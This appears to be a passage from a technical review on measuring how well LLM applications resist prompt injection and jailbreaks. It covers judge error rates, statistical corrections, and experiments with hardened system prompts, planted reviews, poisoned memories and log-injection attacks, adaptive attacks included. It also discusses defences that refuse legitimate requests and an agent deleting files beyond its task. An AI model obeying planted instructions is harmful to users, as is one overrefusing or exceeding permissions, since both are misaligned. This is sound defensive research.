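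| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True bypass rate | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 76% | 90% |
| FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured bypass rate | 46% | 60% |

System B looks 14 points worse only because the judge more readily labels its responses as bypasses. A larger battery or a paired test would make this false difference look more certain, since pairing matches the attacks but doesn't correct the judge's errors. Publishing the judge's overall accuracy doesn't help either. Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to report the judge's performance separately for each system and each attack method.

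### False positives over many attempts

In a k-attempt rate, a single false positive is enough to make a scenario count as broken. If an application defends every attempt and the judge errs independently 1% of the time, the share of scenarios with at least one false positive after 100 attempts is

$$1-0.99^{100} = 63\%$$

If a judge has a false positive rate (FPR) of 1% and its errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly marks at least one of 10 failed attempts as a success is about 10%. Best-of-N, which sends many slightly altered copies of a request, can make 10,000 attempts per request. With that many failed attempts, even an FPR of one in 10,000 gives a 63% chance of at least one false positive.

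Real errors aren't fully independent. If the judge always misreads the refusal in 1% of scenarios and never errs elsewhere, the share of scenarios wrongly counted as bypassed stays at 1% regardless of the number of attempts. With an average FPR of 1%, that share can therefore range from 1% to 63%.

Beyer and colleagues recommend checking the reported successes by hand, especially for attacks with many attempts. This takes little work because nobody has to read the attempts that the judge marked as defended. But the tester has to continue the search after a false alarm, because stopping at the first reported success may miss a real one later.

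### Audits of model judges

Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges on 5,269,564 responses. They ran 10 attack methods against 25 models, using 300 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. One judge was HarmBench's own classifier, and the other came from StrongREJECT, a test with a stricter definition of success. StrongREJECT's judge consistently gave lower success rates, as expected from its stricter definition. The gap between the judges varied, which affects comparisons, with differences of up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models. It varied markedly even among four models derived from the same Mistral 7B model.

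Without human labels, the experiment can't show which judge was more accurate, but it does show that at least one judge's errors depend on the model and the attack. Some attack runs failed to finish, but this affected both judges alike.

In the jailbreak comparison of OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the difference in robustness was significant only under the automated judge's labels. The judge put robustness at 87.5% for o1 and 78.9% for Claude, while human labels put it at 92% and 90%. The judge underrated o1 by 4.5 points and Claude by 11, and this difference in error accounted for most of the apparent gap between them.

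*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a judge's errors depend on writing style. An LLM rewrote 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses, as labelled by a majority of three people, as bullet points, news and stories. A person who had not seen the original labels then labelled the rewritten responses and agreed with the originals at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting rarely changed whether a response was harmful. Bullet points and the news style mostly had small effects on the judges' errors, but stories had larger ones. The last column of the table below applies the error formula to an application with a true bypass rate of 10%.

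| Judge | Missed bypasses: original → story | False positives: original → story | Measured rate if the true rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% | 28.6% → 19.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% | 14.0% → 6.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% | 20.4% → 26.0% |
| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% | 20.6% → 14.2% |

With 50 examples of each kind, each example changes a rate by 2 percentage points. HarmBench's judge missed 12 more harmful responses when they read like stories, which is too many to attribute to chance (the exact McNemar *p* is at most 0.02, however the errors overlapped). WildGuard missed only five more, which could be chance. WildGuard was the most accurate of the four judges on the original responses, but it missed all 50 harmful ones when Eiras and colleagues altered them to make the judge misclassify them. A judge that does well on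 ordinary text can therefore still fail when an attacker can influence its input.

### Near-chance accuracy on suspicious responses

The most pessimistic audit is *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compared four judges with 6,642 human labels. The responses came from four open-weight models, attacked with five methods using 100 HarmBench requests. People rated each response from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and 3 or higher counted as harmful. The research team labelled 2,370 responses and hired labellers did the rest. The team reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of their harmful-or-harmless verdicts.

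On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did little better than guessing. HarmBench's judge was right 45% of the time on unmodified requests to Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of the time on unmodified requests to a larger Gemma model. A stricter or looser threshold wouldn't have fixed this. Across attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, the chance that a judge called JailJudge scored a random harmful response above a random harmless one ranged from 48% to 64%, where guessing would give 50%.

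These figures need careful reading because the research team labelled only responses that StrongREJECT's judge had already flagged as harmful. People rated 5,205 of them harmless and 1,437 harmful. (The paper swaps the two percentages; 78% were harmless.) The team selected responses this way because most attacks end in a plain refusal, and labelling thousands of refusals would have used up the budget. But this removed the easy cases. The harmless responses that remained were ones that StrongREJECT's judge had already misclassified, and similar judges might well misclassify them too.

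Suppose an attack produces 1,000 responses, of which 900 are plain refusals that every judge gets right and 100 are suspicious. A judge that tosses a coin on the suspicious ones is still 95% accurate overall. So the audit shows that judges are near chance on suspicious responses, not on all responses. That is almost as bad for measurement, because the bypass rate in this example depends entirely on how the 100 suspicious responses are judged.

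The selection also means that nobody looked for bypasses that StrongREJECT had missed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are actually harmful. This removes false positives but does not add missed bypasses, so the corrected rates may be too low. In one comparison, the correction moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest, which is unsurprising because the method gives the judge many chances to err.

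Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Keeping only the 41 requests that were easiest to judge raised average accuracy to 70%, from either 57% or 53% (the paper gives both figures). Accuracy improved because the task was easier, but a shop can't leave out a kind of attack just because its results are hard to grade. The audit included no defended systems or proprietary models, and its judges are older, so the numbers may not apply to a current model judge with instructions written for one application.

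### When a new prompt changes the judge's errors

A system prompt affects how an assistant refuses as well as whether it refuses. Suppose a shop's assistant used to refuse with "I'm sorry, I can't do that", and a new prompt tells it to be warm and suggest alternatives. It now answers a demand for half off with "Our best offer this week is 10%, and I'd be happy to apply it." A keyword rule that looks for refusal phrases finds none and wrongly counts the reply as a bypass. If the new prompt instead makes the assistant open every reply with an apology, the same rule will count fewer bypasses, even if the assistant goes on to grant the discount.

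Model judges can have the same problem. If a new prompt only made the assistant answer in a storytelling style, and the error rates from the table above applied, the score would appear to improve by almost 10 points with HarmBench's judge and worsen by almost 6 with Llama Guard 3.

Chouldechova and colleagues also suspect that a judge's error rates change with the length of the response. They cite a finding that measured success rates fall as models write longer responses, although adding words to the end of a harmful answer seldom makes it harmless. They also cite a report that a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm, a mistake they rarely made with other models. Beyer and colleagues cite a study in which judges gave more false positives on models trained with a defence called circuit breakers than on the undefended ones.

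Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, uses simulated scores to show how a judge's bias can hide a real improvement. A developer adds style rules to a system prompt, which makes the application's written feedback shorter and better, with a true gain of 1.5 points out of 25. But the judge favours long answers, and on 60 test items it scores the new version 0.08 points lower, with a 95% interval from −1.15 to 0.98. The developer would conclude that the new prompt did nothing. Arawjo chose the size of the bias to almost exactly cancel the gain, so the example doesn't show how often this happens.

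### Correcting the measured rate

If the shop knows its judge's error rates, it can solve the error formula for the true bypass rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{measured rate} - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. To use it, the shop needs a calibration set of responses that people have labelled and the judge has graded.

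Suppose the judge flags 40 of 200 attacks as successful, a measured bypass rate of 20%. On a calibration set of 50 real bypasses and 50 defended attacks, it catches 45 of the bypasses and wrongly flags 5 of the defended attacks. Its true positive rate is therefore 90% and its false positive rate is 10%, so the corrected bypass rate is (20 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 12.5%.

The correction removes bias at the price of more uncertainty, because the error rates are themselves estimates. If *m* is the measured rate from *n* attacks, and the calibration set has *n*₁ bypasses and *n*₀ defended attacks, the standard error is approximately

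$$SE = \frac{1}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n}+\frac{\alpha^2\,\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{TPR})}{n_1}+\frac{(1-\alpha)^2\,\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{n_0}}$$

For the shop this is 5.9 points, compared with 2.8 for the uncorrected rate, and the 95% interval is about 1% to 24%. More than 60% of the variance comes from the FPR and only about 1% from the TPR, so the shop would reduce the variance most by labelling more defended attacks. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a method, based on this idea, for choosing how many examples of each kind to label.

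Simulation is an alternative to the formula for estimating the uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, redraws both the data and the judge's error rates 10,000 times, applies the correction each time, and takes the middle 95% of the results.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that a weak judge makes the correction unstable. With a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 40%, the formula divides by 0.2, which multiplies every sampling error by five. The paper also notes that reusing a calibration set for another model assumes that the judge has the same error rates on both. That assumption is risky after a change of prompt. In the storytelling example, HarmBench's judge measured 19% when the true rate was 10%. Correcting the 19% with the judge's error rates for the original style gives (19 − 22)/(88 − 22),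 or −4.5%. The shop therefore needs labelled responses from both prompts.

A measured rate of zero can also be misleading. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied agents that handle transactions over several turns, where the judge detected only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure. In one batch, the judge reported no failures. The correction can't turn a zero into a positive rate, and without human labels a reported 0% puts no limit on the true rate. Suppose the shop's judge reports no bypasses in 50 attacks. By the rule of three, its long-run reported rate could still be as high as 6%. If human reviewers have found that the judge catches only a fifth of real bypasses, the true rate could be as high as about 30%.

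### Small samples of human labels

A second kind of correction doesn't estimate the TPR and FPR separately. In prediction-powered inference, a person labels a random sample of the responses in the test itself, and the estimate is

$$\hat\alpha = \text{human rate in sample} + \lambda\,(\text{judge's rate overall} - \text{judge's rate in sample})$$

The weight λ runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how well the judge tracks the human labels. Suppose a person reads 50 of the shop's 200 responses and finds 6 bypasses (12%), while the judge flagged 11 of the same 50 (22%). Since the judge flagged 20% overall, the sample seems to have a slightly higher bypass rate than the full set. With λ at 1, the estimate is 12% + (20% − 22%), or 10%.

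evalstats, the open-source package that Arawjo presented in September 2026, applies this method to small tests. It needs at least 50 judged items and 15 human labels for each version, and Arawjo advises 30 labels. The tester has to choose the sample at random and, for a paired comparison, label the responses to the same attacks under both prompts. Anyone who wants to tune the judge needs other data for that, since a judge tuned on the labelled responses would seem better than it is.

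In the example with the length-biased judge, correcting the result with 15 labels per version changed the measured loss of 0.08 points to a gain of 1.43, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. Over 60 random samples, the corrected gain averaged 1.46 points, close to the true 1.5, and the correction reversed the verdict about 63% of the time.

The judge's contribution depends on ρ², the squared correlation between its scores and the human ones. With *N* judged items, of which people label *N*_lab, the labels are worth as much as

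$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{1-\rho^2\,(1-N_{\text{lab}}/N)}$$

human labels on their own. At a ρ² of 0.4, which Arawjo suggests as the minimum to aim for, 30 labels among 300 judged responses are worth 47. For a battery of 50 attacks with 15 labels, the figure is only 21. The shop would do better to have someone read all 50.

The correction is still needed when the judge agrees well with people. Cohen's κ measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and researchers commonly call anything above 0.8 almost perfect. In one of Arawjo's simulations with yes-or-no scores, a judge with a κ of 0.81 still produced a false significant difference about 37% of the time, compared with 5% for a sound test. Even a judge that agrees with a person on all 30 labels in a small sample could be wrong up to 10% of the time, but the current version of evalstats treats it as perfect. Arawjo suggests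 adding one invented false positive and one invented miss to each version's labels.

For yes-or-no results, Arawjo has validated only the corrected *t*-tests, so evalstats uses a paired *t*-test instead of McNemar's test. The correction also doesn't yet work with repeated runs of the same attack. Random sampling is inefficient when bypasses are rare. At a bypass rate of 5%, 30 labels will include one or two bypasses on average.

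For a robust application, it's often better to read every flagged response and a random sample of the rest. Suppose the judge flags 20 of 200 responses and a person confirms that 12 are bypasses. The person then reads 60 of the other 180 and finds one missed bypass, which suggests three among the 180. The estimated bypass rate is 15/200, or 7.5%. The true rate is unlikely to be much lower, since the person has already found 13 bypasses, but it could be much higher. One miss in 60 is consistent with as many as 16 among the 180, which would make the rate 14%.

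### The case for imperfect judges

Beyer and colleagues also present counterarguments to their criticism. Language is ambiguous, so no definition of a successful attack will settle every case. Researchers keep improving the definitions and the judges, and automated judging is the only practical way to grade responses at scale. Machine learning has also made progress with flawed measures before. For example, image generation advanced quickly even though its standard metrics often disagreed with human perception.

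The argument is convincing for an experiment with five million responses, which no team of people could read. It also holds for large effects, since almost any judge would show an improvement if a defence cut the true bypass rate from 90% to 10%. It is weaker for a developer checking whether a new prompt is 5 percentage points better than the old one, because a change in the judge's errors could easily be that large.

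Scale is also less of an obstacle for a single application. At a minute each, one person can read 200 responses in under three and a half hours, and exact checks can detect planted codes and forbidden refunds. Even for research on new attacks and defences, Beyer and colleagues ask for only about 100 responses to be checked by hand. That sample gives a rough estimate of the judge's errors, but it should be enough to show whether the judge has stopped working on the new responses.

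## Experiments on hardened system prompts

Hardening a system prompt usually means adding a few sentences that tell the model which text to distrust and which requests to refuse. In 2026 several research teams attacked applications with and without such sentences. The bypass rate fell in most of their experiments, though the reduction ranged from almost none to almost complete, and in a few cases it seems to have risen.

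### Reductions on average

*Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) reports one of the cleanest experiments. It studied applications in which a language model tells the user the verdict of a solver, a program that decides logic problems. The attacker plants text in the logic formula or in a note beside it to make the model report the opposite verdict. Each problem has a yes-or-no answer, so a few lines of code can check the model's conclusion, and the experiment hardly needs a judge.

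The hardened prompt labeled the formula and the notes as untrusted, gave the solver's verdict priority, and told the model to ignore any instructions in the rest of the input. The experiment tested five open-weight models against four attacks, with 24 problems per attack, under both prompts and at temperature zero. This produced 480 responses per prompt.

| Model | Attack success, ordinary prompt | Attack success, hardened prompt |
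|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 91% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 53% | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 28% | 1% |
| **All five** | **61%** | **14%** |

If the 480 responses were independent, the 95% interval for the 47-point fall would be about 42 to 53 points. That interval is too narrow for predicting the prompt's effect on a sixth model. Treating each model's fall as one observation gives an interval of about 24 to 71 points. The prompt very probably helps a model of this kind, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

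Huang and Deng then wrote two attacks for the hardened prompt. These succeeded 64% and 75% of the time under the ordinary prompt, and 43% and 22% under the hardened one. The first clearly regained much of the success rate that earlier attacks had lost to hardening. The second, although also written for that prompt, did not clearly outperform the two ordinary attacks that used notes as well. Those still succeeded 17% and 18% of the time, and with 120 responses per attack, the difference from 22% could be due to chance.

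Some wrong answers were hard to spot because the model repeated the solver's verdict correctly and then drew the opposite conclusion. Hardening reduced these hidden failures by about the same proportion as the visible ones. Total failures fell from 295 to 68, and the hidden share was 57% before hardening and 53% after, so hidden failures fell from about 168 to 36. These counts contradict Huang and Deng's claim that hardening barely helps with hidden failures.

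Google's study of a coding assistant reports a similar reduction for simple attacks and a smaller one for longer conversations. Roshan and Nagesh (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems*, added about 500 tokens (a few hundred words) of security guidelines to every agent in the assistant. Their abstract, which names neither the model nor the judge, gives failure rates over "150+" single-turn scenarios and 32 multi-turn ones. The percentages fit these counts:

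| Scenarios | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | 30 of 154 (19.48%) | 4 of 154 (2.60%) |
| Multi-turn | 24 of 32 (75.00%) | 15 of 32 (46.88%) |

For the single-turn scenarios, McNemar's test gives a *p* below 0.0001 no matter how many scenarios failed both before and after hardening. The multi-turn result is less certain: *p* is 0.004 if hardening fixed nine scenarios and broke none, but 0.11 if it fixed 17 and broke eight. The hardened assistant still failed in nearly half of the multi-turn scenarios (95% interval 31% to 64%). Roshan and Nagesh found that attackers needed more turns after hardening, and that the attacks that still worked looked like ordinary coding requests.

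How effective a prompt looks on average also depends on which attacks are included. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) had GPT-4o-mini classify security logs containing text planted by attackers, summarise them or recommend a response. They tested 120 malicious logs for each combination of task, attack class and defence. Labelling each field and telling the model that field values were data, not instructions, cut the average attack success rate from 26.6% to 17.3%. However, two of the four attack classes almost never succeeded even without this defence, and excluding them, the rate fell from about 50% to 33%.

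In the classification task, one of the two remaining classes fell from 68% to 15%, while the other stayed at 17%. The intervals are about 7 to 9 points either side. Adding more defences didn't always help. When Pandey and Bhujang also restricted the output to a fixed set of answers, the class that had fallen to 15% rose back to 33%.

### The same instruction on six models

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested assistants that remember things about their users between conversations. The attacker planted text in a document to make the assistant save a false memory about the user. Each of the 500 test cases combined a reusable attack template with a different pairing of document and false memory. An LLM then judged whether the saved memory matched the one the attacker intended.

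Pulipaka and colleagues compared two hardened prompts. The simple one told the assistant not to form memories from instructions in outside content. GEPA, an automatic prompt optimiser, produced the other by repeatedly rewriting those directions in response to attacks that got past them. The last column of the table below gives results for a version of the attack that the researchers developed with access to the defended prompt.

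| Model | No defence | Simple hardening | Optimised prompt | Optimised prompt, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 96.8% | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 94.6% | 1.2% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 21.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 86.6% | 6.2% | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 89.4% | 0.4% | 25.2% |

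(The table in the paper gives 25.2% for DeepSeek under the adaptive attack, and the running text gives 21.8%.)

The simple instruction stopped every attack on Gemini but almost none on GPT-5.4, a difference too large to be due to chance with 500 cases per model. The optimised prompt brought the bypass rate below 7% on all six models. It still worked against the adaptive attack on Claude and Gemini, but Kimi's bypass rate rose from 6.2% to 64.6%.

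The zeros need some care, because all 500 cases share an attack template. A zero shows mainly that this one template failed many times.

The differences may also not come from the models alone. Pulipaka and colleagues tested each model in a set-up resembling its provider's own, and these set-ups presented documents and memories differently. When they moved GPT-5.5 to set-ups in the style of Claude's and Gemini's, attacks on the undefended model worked less often. The attacker's goal mattered too. In another 200 cases, where the false memory was meant to change the assistant's actions, simple hardening cut Kimi's rate from 81% to 53%, a fall of 28 points compared with 8 in the table.

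### A worked case: 6 to 10 and 5 to 0

The same instruction can protect one model, do nothing for another and perhaps make a third more vulnerable. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) seems to report a case where an instruction made a model more vulnerable. The experiment uses a concert-information site called TicketOracle, whose assistant answers questions by fetching web pages. The attacker tries to make it fetch internal administration pages that outsiders can't reach. The hardened prompt lists the addresses the assistant may fetch and tells it to refuse all others. The list is only text in the prompt, so the software still fetches whatever the model requests.

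Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested seven models in April 2026. When the attacker typed directly into the chat, 143 of 280 attempts succeeded under the ordinary prompt. They report that the hardened prompt blocked this kind of attack on every model. They then planted the attack in a concert review, which the assistant read when an innocent user asked about the event. An attempt counted as a success if the assistant fetched the forbidden page and repeated its contents to the user.

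| Model | Ordinary prompt | Hardened prompt | Fisher's exact *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.09 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.03 |
| Five others | 0 of 10 each | 0 of 10 each | 1 |

Fisher's exact test suits two sets of trials that nobody has matched one to one. Llama withstood 4 of its 20 attempts in all. If the prompt made no difference, the chance that all four would fall among the ten ordinary-prompt attempts is

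$$\binom{10}{4}\Big/\binom{20}{4}=\frac{210}{4845}=4.3\%$$

and doubling it, as in McNemar's test, gives 0.09.

Llama started at six out of ten, and from there even the worst possible outcome, ten out of ten, is not significant (*p* = 0.09). GPT-oss's result meets the usual 5% threshold, but testing seven models raises the chance of a false positive. Dividing the threshold by seven to correct for this gives 0.7%, which neither result meets.

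The *p*-values also assume independent trials, but Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian ran all ten attempts in a single conversation, with the earlier messages still in view. A model that has just complied may be more likely to comply again, and one that has refused may keep refusing. Claude Opus 4.6's refusals of one direct attack shrank over the ten attempts from long explanations to almost single words, which suggests that earlier replies affected later ones. If the correlation between attempts were 0.5, ten attempts would count as about two independent ones, and in the worst case each set of ten would count as a single trial.

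A third problem is that the attack changed along with the prompt, which more trials would not fix. The planted review for the hardened prompt contained extra text aimed at the list of permitted addresses. Llama's rise from 6 to 10 may be due to the stronger attack, and the new prompt may have had no effect or even helped a little.

The table supports fewer conclusions than it first appears to. The attack succeeded ten times on Llama under the hardened prompt, which is enough to show, without any comparison, that the prompt did not protect Llama from this attack. Anyone running TicketOracle on Llama with this prompt would have a serious vulnerability to fix, but the results don't establish that the prompt made Llama worse. There is some evidence that the prompt protected GPT-oss, and this evidence is stronger because the attack was written to get around the prompt. The indirect test can't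 show any benefit for the other five models, since the attack never worked on them in the first place.

To settle that last point, a tester would run both versions of the review against both prompts, starting a new conversation for each attempt. If the true rates were 60% and 100%, a test using the same review in 16 conversations per prompt would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

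Other evidence makes it plausible that hardening a prompt can do harm. *The Model Knows Better* (2026), a study of medical systems built from several cooperating models, compared a hardened system prompt with other defences. Without a defence, 27% to 34% of answers were harmful. The hardened prompt changed that share by at most 5 percentage points, and in some configurations one or both of the simpler defences tested raised it. The strongest evidence is still the FutureBench result described earlier, in which a warning about unreliable passages backfired on o4-mini.

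### Counting the work that still gets done

An assistant that refuses every message has a robustness score of 100%. It is also useless, and a developer who looks only at the score can drift towards it one cautious sentence at a time. Two companion measures guard against this:

- wrongful refusal rate = legitimate requests refused ÷ legitimate requests sent
- task success under attack = attacked runs in which the application completes the user's legitimate task ÷ attacked runs

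The first covers ordinary use. The shop might send its assistant 200 real questions about orders and returns and count how many it refuses. The second matters mostly for indirect injection, where an innocent customer is waiting for an answer. If one of a product's fifty reviews is poisoned, the assistant should ignore the planted instruction and still summarise what buyers think. Refusing to discuss the product would be safe, but it would let anyone who can post a review stop the assistant from answering questions about that product.

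*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) is a platform that runs attacks and defences on 13 datasets of question answering, summarising, retrieval and code completion. It reports both the attack success rate and "utility", which is how well the model does the user's task. The defences are add-ons rather than rewritten system prompts, but they involve the same trade-off between security and utility. The results are averages over the datasets with a small model, Qwen3-4B. In the direct attack, the planted text is just the attacker's request. The adaptive attack rewrites that text in response to the defence.

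| Defence | Utility, no attack | Utility, direct attack | Success, direct attack | Success, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.57 | 56% | 99% |
| PISanitizer (removes suspicious text) | 0.74 | 0.71 | 11% | 86% |
| SecAlign++ (retrains the model) | 0.58 | 0.59 | 4% | 21% |
| PIGuard (blocks flagged inputs) | 0.72 | not reported | 27% | 79% |
| Attention Tracker (blocks flagged inputs) | 0.15 | not reported | 0% | 1% |

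Ranked by attack success alone, Attention Tracker wins easily. Its utility of 0.15 shows why: it blocks most harmless inputs too. On five of the 13 datasets it left no utility at all even without an attack, which is the assistant that refuses everything. (Utility mixes several kinds of score, and some of them stay low even for good summaries, so 0.74 doesn't mean that the model completed 74% of tasks.)

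An application can have high utility and still have a high attack success rate, because one response can do both the user's task and the attacker's. On a question-answering dataset, GPT-5 had a utility of 0.81 under the direct attack, while the attack succeeded 70% of the time. If utility there is the share of correct answers, at least half of the responses did both tasks. Testers should therefore also count the runs in which the application did only the user's task.

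Counting refusals can miss cases where a defended model answers but ignores data it should have processed. In the shop, for example, such a model would reply without refusing but leave out half the reviews. *Security--Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) measured how often this happens. On Llama 3.1 8B, the DefensiveTokens defence cut hijacks from 49.1% to 1.9%, but the share of cases in which the model ignored the data rose from 7.7% to 53.7%. An earlier version of SecAlign did better, cutting hijacks to 0.7% while ignored data rose to 26.1%. With SecAlign, the model also processed the data faithfully more often than it did without a defence.

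The measured refusal rate also depends on which harmless requests the tester sends. In *Enmo Safety* (2026), a test of an external safety layer, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of the harmless questions in one standard set. With no safety layer, it refused 77.8% of the harmless agentic tasks in another set. A developer who used only the first set would miss these refusals. Requests from the application's own logs are a better guide than either set.

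Few studies thoroughly measure whether hardened prompts make assistants worse at legitimate tasks. Pulipaka and colleagues checked that their assistants still saved memories when users asked directly, and they did under both hardened prompts. A harder test would be to have a user ask the assistant to remember something from an attached document, because the prompts warn against that very source. *SearchInject* (2026) measured accuracy on ordinary search questions. Qwen3-4B scored 40.0% under a conventional prompt and 37.8% under a hardened one, while Phi-4-mini's score did not change. Qwen3-4B's drop amounts to two correct answers out of 90, which could easily be chance. The study also could not measure the benefit of hardening, because it confirmed no hijacks even without the hardened prompt.

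Small losses of this kind matter because honest users greatly outnumber attackers. Suppose one in 1,000 conversations with the shop's assistant is an attack, and a new prompt cuts the bypass rate from 20% to 5% but raises wrongful refusals by 2 points. In 1,000 conversations, it would turn away about 20 more honest customers and prevent 0.15 of a bypass, or about 130 customers turned away per bypass prevented. That may be reasonable if a bypass would expose the customer list, but not if it would only produce a rude poem. To detect a rise in wrongful refusals from 2% to 4%, the shop would need roughly 1,100 harmless requests per version if it tested the two versions on independent sets of requests. That is far more than the number of attacks in most test batteries.

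### Effects that recur and effects that depend on the model

Hardened prompts usually lowered the bypass rate for attacks that were not adapted to them. This held for all five of Huang and Deng's models, for Google's assistant, for the direct attacks on TicketOracle, and for all six memory assistants with either prompt. The medical systems are the main exception. The applications and judges had little in common, so the agreement is more convincing than any single result. Some attacks still succeeded in nearly every case, though, and more did when the attacker had several turns or wrote the attack with the defence in mind, which the next section covers.

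How far the rate falls depends on the model, and the rate before hardening doesn't reliably predict the drop. In the solver study, gpt-oss's rate was 37 points higher than Llama's before hardening and only 2 points higher afterwards. The best wording also depends on the model. Pulipaka and colleagues also tested a prompt that marks outside content as untrusted with special tags. Under adaptive attack, Kimi saved the false memory in 3.2% of cases with the tags and 64.6% with the optimised prompt, while DeepSeek saved it in 67.4% with the tags and 25.2% with the optimised prompt.

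The rate of wrongful refusals varies in the same way. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports 220,000 tests of email assistants that had to spot phishing, covering 11 models and 10 kinds of system prompt. One model let through anything from under 1% to 97% of the phishing emails, depending on its prompt. Given the same prompt, models differed about tenfold in the share of legitimate emails they flagged. A company that copies a well-tested prompt but uses a different model therefore can't expect the same protection or the same rate of false alarms.

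Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, studied agents that manage files and found that a fixed attack's success rate on particular models changed between testing periods. Leong's prompt-level defences also worked on some models and not on others. A hardened prompt therefore needs a new test whenever the model changes, and probably now and then even when the model name stays the same.

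Huang and Deng, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, and Leong all advise putting the most important rules in ordinary code. The program can print the solver's verdict itself, refuse to fetch internal addresses, or check a permission before deleting a file. These checks work the same way with any model, but they have limits. In 31 of 42 trials by Leong, an agent with valid permission still deleted files that the permission covered. The shop's checkout can reject any discount above 10%, but the shop still depends on the prompt to stop the assistant from promising one.

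## Tests with attacks the defence was not built for

Hardened prompts did best against attacks that nobody had adapted to them, so a good score on a known battery may not predict how an application will fare against new attacks. It can mislead for three reasons:

- The battery is old or narrow and lacks kinds of attack that now exist.
- The developer tuned the defence on the same attacks, or on close relatives of them.
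- Attackers study the defended application and change their attacks until one works.

Adding new attacks updates an old test set, and holding some attacks back during development prevents developers from tuning the defence to them. Neither helps much in testing against an attacker who adapts, because a fixed list of attacks does not change in response to the defence.

### Kinds of attack that a battery lacks

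In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) sorted indirect prompt injections by nine yes-or-no properties, such as whether the user can see the planted text and whether the text is meant to alter the assistant's memory. Each pair of properties has four possible combinations, making 144 across all pairs. Nine published benchmarks together left 19 of these (13%) untested. The number of attacks in a benchmark was a poor guide to their variety. One benchmark has 208,095 different attacks, all built around four scenarios.

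They then tested whether new kinds of attack changed the results. They took the 40 user tasks from the Workspace part of AgentDojo, a widely used test of LLM agents, and drew one attack goal at random for each. A model rewrote each case so that the attack depended on a condition, concerned the same subject as the user's request, and changed only the content of the assistant's work without adding an action. They did not adapt the attacks to the models under test. The table shows the results without any added defence and gives Wilson intervals calculated from the counts.

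| Model | Successes, 40 original cases | Successes, 40 generated cases | Exact McNemar *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0, or 0% (0% to 9%) | 7, or 17.5% (9% to 32%) | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2, or 5% (1% to 17%) | 10, or 25% (14% to 40%) | at most 0.04 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0, or 0% (0% to 9%) | 18, or 45% (31% to 60%) | below 0.0001 |

(The *p*-values match each generated case with its original. Llama's depends on whether the two original successes were among the ten cases that succeeded later.)

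Chance alone is unlikely to explain any of the three rises, but the intervals are somewhat too narrow. Workspace has only 14 attack goals, so many of the 40 cases share a goal, and each case ran once. Chang and colleagues also chose Luna partly because no original attack had worked on it, so its rate started at zero and could not fall.

The size of the rise is harder to interpret because rewriting a case could change the user's task, the attacker's goal and the criterion for success. Chang and colleagues therefore call the shifts descriptive. For example, getting an assistant to misreport a figure may be easier than getting it to email files to a stranger. It is safe to conclude that a bypass rate of 0% on the original cases did not guarantee 0% on the new ones.

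The original cases were also useless for choosing a defence for Luna, because every defence scored 0% on them. On the generated cases, one attack got past CaMeL, which separates planning from untrusted data and enforces rules on the agent's actions. Three got past PromptArmor, which uses an LLM to remove planted instructions, and three got past a small classifier. Eight got past MELON, which compares the agent's behaviour with and without the user's task. That is one more than succeeded with no defence. Most of these differences could be due to chance. The defences differed more in usefulness, with the agent completing 90% of the users' tasks with PromptArmor, 40% with the classifier and 27.5% with CaMeL.

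### Leakage between building and testing

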